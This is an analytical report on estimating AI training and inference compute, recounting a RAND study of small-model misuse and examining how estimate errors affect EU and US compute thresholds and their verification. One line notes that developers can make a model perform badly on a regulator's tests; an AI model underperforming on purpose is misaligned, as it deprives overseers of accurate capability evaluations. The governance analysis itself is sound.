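For a whole service, the estimator multiplies the tokens served by the compute per token. Google, which occasionally publishes its token count, reported in *I/O 2026* (2026) that its products processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, about 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Outside developers' use of its models accounted for about 19 billion tokens a minute, roughly a quarter of the May total. Developers' use had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by late October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

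The estimate depends directly on the models' active parameter counts, which Google does not publish, so the table uses assumed values. The figure of 3 billion parameters represents a small model of the kind that could write search summaries, while 30 and 100 billion are the rough estimates given earlier for fast and top models. The table compares a month of Google's traffic in May 2026 with the training of Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 x 10^26 FLOP and listed in mid-2026 as the largest known training run.

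| Assumed active parameters | FLOP per month | Share of Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.9 x 10^25 | 4% |
| 30 billion | 1.9 x 10^26 | 38% |
| 100 billion | 6.4 x 10^26 | 128% |

The true figure is an average over many models, and nothing Google has published narrows this range much.

Caching can affect an estimate of inference compute as much as the size of the model does. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, counting input and output. If they all used a model of Kimi's size and every token needed a full pass, this would take 3.8 x 10^24 FLOP, excluding attention. If instead there were 25 input tokens for each output token and 95% of the input came from a cache, the total would be 3.3 x 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth as much. A company that publishes its token count should therefore also publish how many were cached.

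The supply of chips sets only a loose upper limit on such estimates. Epoch AI calculates that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could serve 20 billion output tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Much of this 40-fold drop comes from counting only output tokens. Including the prompts, the chips could process 180 billion tokens per second in the first case and about 65 billion in the second. The newsletter Exponential View, which Epoch AI cites, puts actual traffic across all providers at about 5 billion tokens per second.

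Growth in chips' computing capacity is also a poor guide to growth in the amount of text they can produce. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), agentic inference capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity, measured as the total peak rate of 8-bit operations, grew only 2.6 times. The inference figure uses a new index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). A projection of agents' token output based on FLOP/s alone would have underestimated the year's growth by more than 40%.

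Compute growth also can't be inferred from token growth alone. Google's token count grew about sevenfold in the year to May 2026, but its inference compute may have grown by a different factor. A shift to smaller models or more caching would reduce the FLOP per token, while longer contexts would increase it.

### When inference overtakes training

A model's inference compute eventually exceeds its training compute if enough people use it. Training takes six FLOP per active parameter per token, and inference takes two. The two totals are equal when

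2 x parameters x tokens served = 6 x parameters x training tokens

The parameters cancel out, which leaves

tokens served = 3 x training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its break-even point is about 47 trillion tokens. A service with a million users who each make ten 650-token requests a day would take almost 20 years to process that many. All of Google's products combined, at their May 2026 rate, would take about 11 hours, though Google spreads its traffic over many models.

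The factor of three assumes that training consists only of ordinary passes over the training data. If pre-training makes up 80% of training compute and reinforcement learning or other stages make up the rest, the break-even point rises to 3.75 times the pre-training tokens. Cached tokens hardly count toward this point, while long contexts lower it if training mostly used shorter texts.

Inference can overtake training much sooner when measured in chip time than in FLOP. If training runs at 40% utilisation and inference at 10%, each FLOP of inference takes four times as long. Inference will then have used as much chip time as training once the service has processed three-quarters as many tokens as the model trained on.

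Developers' overall division of computing capacity between training and inference is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, after giving research and development the larger share in 2024. Research and development includes experiments, which used more capacity than final training runs in 2024. If the same was true in 2025, OpenAI's chips spent more than twice as long serving models as on final training runs. But if utilisation was 10% for inference and 40% for training, inference would need four times the chip time to match training in FLOP, so the final training runs could still have used more compute.

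## A governance study built on profiled models

Profiling gives the compute for one request, and multiplying by the number of requests gives the compute for a whole project. In the RAND paper "Small models, big threats", Puri uses this method to ask whether controls on large amounts of compute also stop people from misusing small AI models. Puri concludes that the controls don't stop this misuse, and that simply tightening them would not help, because ordinary businesses and researchers use at least as much compute as the misuse does. The calculations support the first conclusion fairly well, but several of the numbers behind the second are wrong, one by a factor of at least 10,000.

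The paper counts a model as "low-compute" if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters. Such models mostly escape the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model with 30 billion parameters would reach it only after training on about 56 trillion tokens, and the highest count among the European Commission's worked examples is 36 trillion. The other control that Puri discusses is the US restriction on exports of fast AI chips. Consumer graphics cards can handle some of the same work but are largely exempt, according to IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*

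### Evidence that small models are improving

Puri took scores for more than 5,000 open language models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

This size is the 25th percentile among all models that had reached the score, meaning a quarter of them were smaller. It can fall because people upload more small models, even if the best small model has not improved. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned models to do well on these benchmarks, so a good score does not prove that a model is useful.

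The compute estimates assume that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for the misuse that the paper considers. Puri cites a study in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, but concedes that the case is not fully proven.

### From single outputs to whole workloads

Puri ran five open models in FP16 on one V100 chip: the language models Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-speech model from Meta, and OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper. Using nvprof, Puri recorded how FLOP and memory traffic changed with the batch size, the length of the text or audio, the image size and the number of denoising steps. Each set of measurements gave a curve for estimating the compute at other settings.

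Puri checked nvprof against theory for matrix multiplication and text generation, but reports no such check for the image and audio models.

Puri then chose four past cases of fraud, disinformation and image abuse, estimated how many outputs a model would have to generate to match each one, and added up the compute. Two are text workloads, one is an image workload and one is a conversation in real time that combines speech and text. Dividing by the time available gives the speed that the hardware must reach:

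FLOP/s needed = FLOP for all text, images, speech and transcripts / seconds available

The same sum with bytes instead of FLOP gives the memory speed needed.

Since nobody knows the exact size of each workload, Puri used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. Each trial drew a model size between 2 and 30 billion parameters, a number of outputs, a length and a time limit, with every value in a range equally likely, and applied the same draw to all the outputs in the workload. This makes the results more spread out than drawing separately for each output, which would have let large and small values cancel out.

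According to the appendix, the reported range runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the trials, though a figure caption gives the 5th and 95th. Puri then multiplied the upper end by ten to allow for omitted work, such as background research and reasoning tokens, and divided the lower end by ten to allow for more efficient software.

For the workload with the longer texts, the simulation's middle 95% at two FLOP per parameter per output token runs from about 1.0 x 10^16 to 4.4 x 10^17 FLOP, a 44-fold range. The widening makes this a 4,400-fold range, so more than half of the final width on a logarithmic scale comes from a judgement about what the simulation left out.

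### How large the misuse workloads are

The table recalculates the three workloads that last for days or weeks, using the smallest and largest values in Puri's sampling ranges before any widening. The image row assumes a diffusion transformer with 2 billion parameters that makes two passes per denoising step. Stable Diffusion XL has a different design, so that row is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

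| Misuse workload | Total output | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Longer texts | 0.25 to 12.5 million tokens | 1 x 10^15 to 7.5 x 10^17 |
| Shorter texts | 2.5 to 10 million tokens | 1 x 10^16 to 6 x 10^17 |
| Images | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 3 x 10^18 to 2.4 x 10^20 |

The largest text total comes from

2 x 30 billion parameters x 12.5 million tokens = 7.5 x 10^17 FLOP

This leaves out the prompts. Adding 150 prompt tokens per text, the length Puri used for profiling, would raise the upper end for the shorter texts to 1.5 x 10^18 FLOP. The paper's list of sampling ranges gives the image workload zero images and 75,000 to 150,000 texts, but the description of the case shows that these entries are in the wrong columns.

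All these totals are tiny by the standards of AI regulation. The EU's threshold for training compute is 13 million times the 7.5 x 10^17 FLOP above. That 7.5 x 10^17 FLOP would cover about 82,000 requests of 650 tokens to a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, or 82 for each employee of a company with 1,000 staff.

Puri finds that a large part of every range lies within the capacity of one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, neither of which was under export controls when the paper appeared. Ten V100s would exceed the upper bound of every case, even after the ranges are widened. Puri says such a cluster would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

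The recount mostly supports this. Finishing the largest text workload in 15 days, the shortest time Puri allows, takes 0.6 trillion FLOP/s, less than 1% of a V100's FP16 peak. Memory bandwidth is the tighter limit. A 30-billion-parameter FP16 model has 60 GB of weights, and reading them for every token requires about 580 GB per second. A V100 provides 900 GB per second. Ten times the required bandwidth would be 5,800 GB per second, which ten V100s could supply.

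The largest image workload, spread over 50 days, needs about 56 trillion FLOP/s, or 560 trillion after widening. Ten V100s have a combined FP16 peak of 1,250 trillion FLOP/s, so they would need 45% utilisation, which is possible but leaves little margin.

The real-time conversation may be an exception, because the system has only a second or two to answer. At the 97.5th percentile, reading the language model's weights requires memory bandwidth of about 1,100 GB per second, or 11,000 after the tenfold widening. The widened figure is about a fifth more than ten V100s can supply, but storing the weights in 8 bits would halve it, so the exception hardly affects the argument.

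The study compares the chips' speed but not their memory capacity. A V100 has at most 32 GB of memory, so a 30-billion-parameter model does not fit on one chip in FP16, the format Puri profiled. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 15 GB and fits.

### Five ordinary workloads

To find out whether regulators could lower compute limits far enough to block misuse, Puri also estimated the compute for five ordinary business and research workloads. The table converts the paper's totals from trillions of FLOP to FLOP and adds a recount of each.

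| Ordinary workload | Size | Puri's estimate, FLOP | Recount, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition in a self-driving car | 4 hours of driving | 10^16 to 10^17 | 9 x 10^15 |
| Protein structure prediction | 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 | 6 x 10^16 to 5 x 10^17 |
| Call-centre transcription | 8 hours, 20 staff | 10^13 to 10^14 | 7 x 10^14 to 4 x 10^16 |
| Screening email for phishing | 8 hours, 1,000 staff | 10^14 to 10^15 | 2 x 10^15 to 1 x 10^16 |
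| Training a recommendation model | One training run | 10^18 to 10^19 | 1 x 10^14 |

The object recognition estimate is sound. Puri assumes 80 billion FLOP per image and eight cameras that each take one image per second. Over four hours, the total is 9.2 x 10^15 FLOP, just under the bottom of the printed range. At ten images per second, the total would be close to the top.

**Protein structures.** Puri estimated compute from the hardware, assuming that the 40 graphics cards used for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, ran at 10% to 90% of their peak. The description gives no running time, so nobody can repeat the calculation from it. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* allows a rough check. It reports 1.1 minutes on a V100 for a protein with 384 residues (its building blocks), so 559 proteins of that length would take about ten hours. With the V100's FP32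 peak of about 15.7 trillion FLOP/s and Puri's utilisation range, this gives 6 x 10^16 to 5 x 10^17 FLOP for one version of the model. AlphaFold's developers ran five versions and kept the best prediction, which would multiply the total by five. Puri's compute range is therefore plausible.

**Transcription.** The amount of audio is 8 hours x 3,600 seconds x 20 employees, or 576,000 seconds. The paper prints 572,000, a harmless slip. The total compute is much further off. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe Whisper's design, which is enough to count its operations. The model cuts audio into 30-second segments, and its encoder turns each one into 1,500 positions, which it treats like tokens. A layer of width d has about 12d^2 weights, and every position attends to all 1,500, so a segment takes

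FLOP = 1,500 x layers x (24 x width^2 + 4 x 1,500 x width)

| Whisper model | Layers | Width | FLOP per segment | FLOP for 19,200 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4 | 384 | 3.5 x 10^10 | 6.7 x 10^14 |
| Large | 32 | 1,280 | 2.3 x 10^12 | 4.3 x 10^16 |

Even the smallest model therefore needs almost seven times as much compute as the top of Puri's range, and the largest needs more than 400 times as much. The count covers only the encoder, and the decoder, which writes the transcript, would add roughly a quarter to it at 100 tokens per segment.

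Padding may explain the error. OpenAI's code pads short clips to 30 seconds, according to *Moonshine* (2024), a paper on a rival speech recogniser. If Puri measured only clips shorter than that, the FLOP would have risen with clip length only because the decoder output more words. Extending that slope to a full day of audio would leave out nearly all the encoder's compute. For the smallest Whisper model, it would give about 10^14 FLOP, the top of the printed range. But Puri's paper does not give the clip lengths behind the curve, so this explanation is only a guess.

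**Email screening.** The workload is 1,000 employees x 100 emails x 100 tokens. The paper prints the product as 800,000 tokens, but it is 10 million. With the 500 million parameters that Puri assumes, the total is

2 x 500 million x 10 million = 1 x 10^16 FLOP

which is ten times the top of the printed range. The model may be smaller than Puri thought. The weights in eric707's *morphish*, apparently a user's copy of the Nvidia phishing detector on which Puri based the estimate, take up 438 MB. At four bytes each that is about 110 million parameters, which would lower the total to about 2 x 10^15 FLOP, still above the printed range.

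The row for the recommendation model, which predicts whether a person will click on an advertisement, has by far the largest error. Puri profiled one batch of its training with nvprof and multiplied the result by 300,000, for 300 "epochs" of 1,000 batches each.

Most of the model's parameters are in embedding tables, which add nothing to the count. Facebook's *dlrm_s_criteo_kaggle.sh*, the script for training the model on this dataset, lists the sizes of the layers that do multiply. They have only about 474,000 weights. With 128 examples in each batch, training takes

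6 x 474,000 x 128 = 3.6 x 10^8 FLOP per batch

Multiplying by 300,000 gives 1.1 x 10^14 FLOP. The printed range of 10^18 to 10^19 is about 10,000 to 100,000 times higher. Padding could not explain this gap, and a larger batch could explain it only if it held more than a million examples.

The "epochs" are also doubtful. *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of about 45 million examples collected over seven days, six of them used for training. At 128 examples per batch, one pass through the training data takes about 301,000 batches, so Puri's 300 epochs add up to a single pass. Facebook's script reports progress every 1,024 batches, and Puri may have counted each report as an epoch. Even 300 full passes would take only 3.3 x 10^16 FLOP, one-thirtieth of the bottom of the printed range.

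Puri's test of the profiler would not have revealed any of the errors in the last three rows. At least one, the one in the email total, arose when Puri scaled up to a whole workload. A rough hand calculation of each final total would have caught all three.

### Whether ordinary work needs more compute than misuse

Puri's claim that each of the ordinary workloads needs more compute than all of the misuse workloads is false even by the paper's own figures. The printed range for transcription, 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP, is below the smallest text workload, which takes 10^15 FLOP. The range for email screening only just reaches 10^15.

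The claim still fails after the rows are corrected. The corrected counts for transcription and email screening are higher but still well below the largest text workload, and the one for the recommendation model falls below every misuse workload. Only protein structure prediction comes close to 7.5 x 10^17 FLOP, and it might be above or below depending on the proteins and how many versions of the model the researchers run.

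Images are a bigger problem for the claim. By the rough count above, the largest image workload takes 2.4 x 10^20 FLOP, 24 times the top of Puri's highest range. Even if Stable Diffusion XL needed only a tenth as much compute as the assumed model, the image workload would still exceed the printed figure for every ordinary workload.

A related claim is that the compute for one academic experiment could generate "hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content". If the experiment is the protein one, its 10^18 FLOP would let a 2-billion-parameter model generate 250 million tokens, so the claim holds only if each token counts as a piece. Those tokens would make 2.5 million texts of 100 tokens each. The same compute would produce about 600 images with the assumed image model at its largest size and 50 steps per image.

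The ranking of the two groups also depends on how much work each example includes. Puri's protein example covers 559 proteins, but *Proteome-scale Deployment of Protein Structure Prediction Workflows on the Summit Supercomputer* (2022) reports predictions for 35,634, or 64 times as many. The call-centre example covers one day. Over 250 working days, transcription with the largest Whisper model would take about 10^19 FLOP, more than any of the text workloads. The compute for the misuse workloads also depends on their chosen size, although Puri limited this problem by matching their sizes to past events.

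### What remains of the argument about thresholds

The finding that the misuse workloads are small still holds after the recount. It depends on text generation, which is easy to check, and on hardware limits with a tenfold margin, so correcting the ordinary workloads does not affect it.

The argument that regulators cannot simply lower their thresholds also still holds, but for a different reason. A threshold cannot separate two groups whose compute overlaps, whether or not one group uses more. The corrected figures overlap. Four hours of driving takes about as much compute as a small text workload, and predicting 559 protein structures takes about as much as a large one.

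Export controls restrict what a chip can do, not how long its owner runs it, so speed is a better comparison than total compute. Puri's self-driving car processes eight images per second at 80 billion FLOP each, which requires 0.64 trillion FLOP/s, while the largest text workload requires 0.58 trillion. A limit on chip speed low enough to block the text workload would also block the car, and someone willing to wait longer could get around the limit with a slower chip.

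The study gives much less evidence about the EU's threshold, which applies to training compute. Four of the five ordinary workloads are inference, and the fifth is a recommendation model far too small to be relevant. Simple arithmetic is more useful. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would take 8.4 x 10^22 FLOP, so a threshold that covered it would have to be below 10^23, the European Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model. A threshold that low would classify almost every general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk".

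### Objections and alternatives

The first of three objections Puri answers is that limits on compute at least prevent large-scale misuse of AI. Puri accepts this for threats such as mass surveillance, where more compute directly increases the harm, but replies that small projects can also do great damage. The example is the workload with the shorter texts, which Puri matched to a campaign thought to have influenced a major political event. This reply depends on how much influence the campaign had, which can't be determined by measuring compute.

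The second objection is that existing rules already deal with the risk. Puri replies that all the models considered fall below the EU's threshold and run on chips that are not under export controls. This shows only that rules based on compute do not cover them. Laws against fraud, for instance, apply whatever hardware the fraudster used.

The third objection is that companies have enough commercial reason to protect themselves. Puri cites surveys in which organisations said they were struggling with AI threats, often because they lacked money or expertise.

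As alternatives, Puri suggests testing what models can do, using AI for defence, building filters and watermarks into models, and making institutions harder to deceive. Puri acknowledges that developers can make a model do badly on a regulator's tests, and that a filter may be unable to tell a fraudulent phone script from an ordinary sales call.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) had already made the study's basic argument, that small models, open models and decentralised computing were undermining policies built on what it calls the "Big Compute" paradigm. Puri quantified the argument.

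The public record of Puri's paper lists one version, dated 29 January 2026, and no journal or conference. No published response seems to have checked its figures. A later RAND report by Sytsma (2026), *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, reaches a compatible view, though it does not respond to Puri. It concludes that export controls can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities but may not contain them permanently, and that long-run policy should focus on whatever turns a model into a source of harm.

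## How governance findings depend on the estimates

Even if Puri's text workloads were ten times larger than estimated, they would still be less than a millionth of the EU's training threshold. Findings about which models a law covers rarely have such a margin. Each law sets its threshold at a single number, and for a model near that number, an ordinary error in the estimate can change whether the model is counted as covered.

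### Thresholds in force and adopted

The EU has two compute thresholds. The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. The Act's 2026 amendments did not change the second threshold, as the European Commission's *Article 51* shows (text consolidated on 27 July 2026).

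Three US states set a higher threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers foundation models (general models trained on broad data) trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

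| Law | Threshold, FLOP | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicator) | 2 August 2025 | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 (presumption) | 2 August 2025 | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against cyberattacks |
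| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | 1 January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | 1 January 2027 | Similar to New York's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. EU fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

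The state laws combine compute with revenue, so only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework. In California, a smaller developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP still has to report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model. An error in the compute estimate therefore matters most for large companies.

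California's statute counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Unlike the Commission's guidelines, it has no error margin and no rule for synthetic data. A developer whose model is near 10^26 FLOP therefore has to decide for itself how much error to allow and how to treat synthetic data. The public does not see the resulting estimate, because the transparency report must include details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but need not include its training compute.

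The EU's lower compute threshold is based on estimates. The European Commission chose 10^23 FLOP after looking at how much compute developers had typically used to train models with about a billion parameters. It had first proposed a different figure, when its examples included several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. It then dropped those examples because universities and non-profits had trained the models purely for research, and changed the threshold.

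An executive order of October 2023 also set a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in the United States, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### What an error does near a threshold

Suppose an outsider estimates a model's training compute at 6 x 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The chance that the true value is above 10^25 depends on how good the estimate is. A convenient assumption is that the error is log-normal, which makes it symmetrical as a ratio: the true value is as likely to be more than twice the estimate as less than half of it. If the 90% range extends by a factor r in each direction, the calculation is

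z = 1.645 x log(threshold / estimate) / log(r)

The chance of being over the threshold is the share of a normal distribution that lies above z. The constant 1.645 is the number of standard deviations from the mean that leaves 5% in each tail. For an estimate of 6 x 10^24 and a range of a factor of 3, z is 0.76 and the chance is 22%. The columns below use the ranges of Epoch AI's three confidence grades.

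| Estimate, FLOP | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 x 10^24 | 4% | 19% | 28% |
| 6 x 10^24 | 22% | 36% | 40% |
| 10^25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 x 10^25 | 85% | 69% | 63% |

With the widest range, the chance that a model is above the threshold stays between 28% and 63% while the estimate rises almost sevenfold. An estimate this uncertain is weak evidence of which side of the threshold a model is on. With the uncertainty of Epoch AI's "speculative" grade, the estimate of 2.2 x 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 leaves about a one in three chance that the model is below the threshold.

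We can be 95% sure that a model is below the threshold only if its compute estimate is below the threshold divided by r. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the estimate has to be below 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP for the best grade and 3.2 x 10^23 FLOP for the worst, "speculative". For us to be equally sure that a model is above the threshold, a "speculative" estimate would have to exceed 3.1 x 10^26 FLOP, which is not far below the largest known training run.

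The developer has better information, but its reports can also leave it unclear whether a model exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported figure, so a model reported at between 7.7 x 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP may be over the threshold, and one reported at between 10^25 and 1.4 x 10^25 may be under it. A provider notifying theOmmission must state the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 x 10^25. With a 30% margin, the true value could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 x 10^25, so the second digit carries little information.

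Uncertainty also affects counts of models. Suppose three models have estimates of 6 x 10^24 FLOP, accurate to within a factor of 10, and two have estimates of 2 x 10^25 FLOP, accurate to within a factor of 3. Counting by the estimates alone puts two models above the threshold, while adding up the probabilities from the table gives an expected number of 2.8. A study of how many models a law covers could report both numbers, since calculating the probabilities requires no extra data.

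Real errors are less smoothly distributed than this curve. Someone who reads the wrong line of a datasheet is off by exactly a factor of two, and estimates that share a source all err in the same direction. The percentages are best read as a guide to how much an estimate can establish.

### Notice before training

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before they start a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative compute before pre-training begins. At that point the developer can profile a few batches to learn the compute per token, but has only planned figures for the number of tokens, the running time and the utilisation.

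When a model's estimated compute is close to the threshold, a small change in training plans can put it over. Suppose a developer intends to use 9 x 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and has not decided how much to use for later training. If later training takes up 20% of the total, as it did for DeepSeek's R1, the total will be 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must therefore keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use.

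This monitoring continues after release. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include everything the provider later does to the model. A model could therefore be below the threshold when it is released and cross it months later through further training.

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model should not count as a systemic risk because it is less capable than the most advanced models. If the model is unfinished, the evidence may include forecast benchmark scores, for example from scaling analyses, which predict performance from planned size and compute. The argument then depends on forecasts of both the compute and the resulting performance. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Existing or planned safeguards are not grounds for an exemption.

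California's definition of a frontier developer also covers anyone who has started to train a frontier model and has used, "or intends to use", more than 10^26 operations. An early text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* did not mention intention. It covered a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" such a model, which makes it less clear when a developer that plans to exceed the threshold would first be covered.

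### Forecasts of how many models a threshold will cover

Regulators need to know how many models they will have to supervise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of released models above each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold, FLOP | Count in April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
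| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast divides up the total compute available for AI. Kumar and Manning estimated that this total grows 6.3-fold a year based on past training runs, and 3.4-fold based on a more detailed analysis of chip supply. They gave the second estimate three times as much weight, a choice they acknowledge is subjective, and got 4.1-fold. They then assigned 40% of the compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models for release. Finally, they spread this amount over models of different sizes, using the pattern they found in Epoch AI's data from 2017 to 2023.

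In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest training run used about 90% of the training compute. Those in the next tenfold band used 8.6%, and those in the band below that used 1%. (The paper prints 0.010% for the last figure, but the FLOP totals beside it give 1%.) Each band used roughly a tenth as much compute as the one above it, and so did each model in it, so every band held about the same number of models.

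The forecast depends on estimates because many of the 296 training-compute figures behind it are Epoch AI's own. The simulation varies the growth rate, the share of the largest run and the spread of compute over sizes, but takes the figures for individual models as given. A rough check suggests that errors in these figures would change the forecast little. The two medians imply about 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If those were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale and every estimate were half the true value, about 25 more models would be above 10^25. The median would rise from 165 to 190, well inside the forecast range, which spans a factor of three. Random errors would change it less, since models wrongly placed above the threshold would partly offset those wrongly placed below it. An error of a factor of two can still determine whether a single model is counted as above 10^25 FLOP.

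Missing models are a bigger problem. The forecast uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes models that are widely cited, costly, popular, technically leading or historically important. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, of which only 156 were notable. Even among notable base models released in 2023, only 44 of 70 had a compute estimate. Models near the frontier are less likely to be missing, so the forecast for 10^26 FLOP should be least affected.

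Epoch AI projects, in its median scenario, ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. At a constant growth rate between the last two points, there would be roughly 120 at the end of 2028, which is about 50% above Kumar and Manning's median but within their range. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI's alternative scenarios for 2027 range from about ten models to 80, depending on assumptions about investment, the total number of notable models and how many of those use nearly as much compute as the largest run.

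Even the current count of models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP depends heavily on estimates. Shortly before the rules took effect in August 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The uncertain cases made up 39% of the total.

These counts do not measure how many models are regulated. Some models are not for sale in the EU, and some above 10^23 FLOP, such as speech transcribers, are too narrow to be general-purpose. Companies that modify someone else's model may add to the number of regulated models. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 builds on V3, but a regulator might want to see both. In the US states, the duties fall on developers, and 81 models above 10^26 FLOP could come from far fewer companies.

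The number of models covered will grow as long as the thresholds stay fixed. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and Erben and colleagues have recommended raising it to 10^26. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, that would halve the number of models covered at the end of 2028. The effect would not last long. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months.

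Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would keep the number of newly covered models roughly steady from 2025 to 2028, at a median of 14 to 16 a year, but whether any model was covered would depend on one uncertain figure. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known run in mid-2026, used 5 x 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 5 x 10^25. If that estimate were off by up to a factor of three, the threshold could be anywhere from 1.7 x 10^25 to 1.5 x 10^26. Even a developer with perfect records of its own training could not tell whether the law applied to it unless the regulator published an official figure for the largest run.

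### Who could check a declared figure

A developer knows its own training compute better than anyone else and has the strongest reason to report a low number. The simplest check is to compare an estimate based on operation counts with one based on chip-hours, as Erben and colleagues recommend, and the Commission has the power to demand the information needed. But the developer supplies the inputs to both, so a careful developer could adjust the token count and the utilisation until the two estimates agreed.

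Cloud companies could supply an independent figure for the chip-hours. Heim and co-authors proposed in 2024 that these companies act as intermediaries for regulators, keeping records and verifying what their customers report. The companies already collect most of the data for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip types, chip-hours, power draw and network traffic among the records, and rates such monitoring as ready for use. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

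Setting a warning of this kind requires converting FLOP into chip-hours, and the result depends on the assumed utilisation. On Nvidia's H100, 10^26 FLOP of 16-bit training takes about 94 million chip-hours at 30% utilisation, 70 million at 40% and 56 million at 50%. A cautious provider would set its warning at 56 million, but would then also flag customers who were well below the compute threshold or were using the chips for something other than training.

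Software can help distinguish AI training from other computing work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power use and memory traffic. Nobody was trying to hide the training in those settings, and no one has systematically tested how accurate the classifiers are when a customer disguises it. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads training over several providers. Electricity meters are harder to avoid, but they can't distinguish an AI training run from a climate simulation.

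The larger gap is that cloud records cover only rented chips. A company that trains in its own data centres, as Google and Meta do, has no outside provider to confirm its figures.

Records kept by the chips would close that gap. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, much like those that profilers read. But they were built for debugging, and a chip's owner can access them through its firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. Another proposal is to build small security blocks into the chip that use up a licensed allowance as the chip runs. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the world's chips would have the feature.

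A tamper-proof meter would count the operations a chip executes, including activation recomputation, failed experiments and inference for customers. The Commission excludes most of these, so the meter's reading would not be the number the laws require. A regulator could use the reading as an upper limit and have the developer document what to subtract, but it would then still be relying on the developer's own figures.

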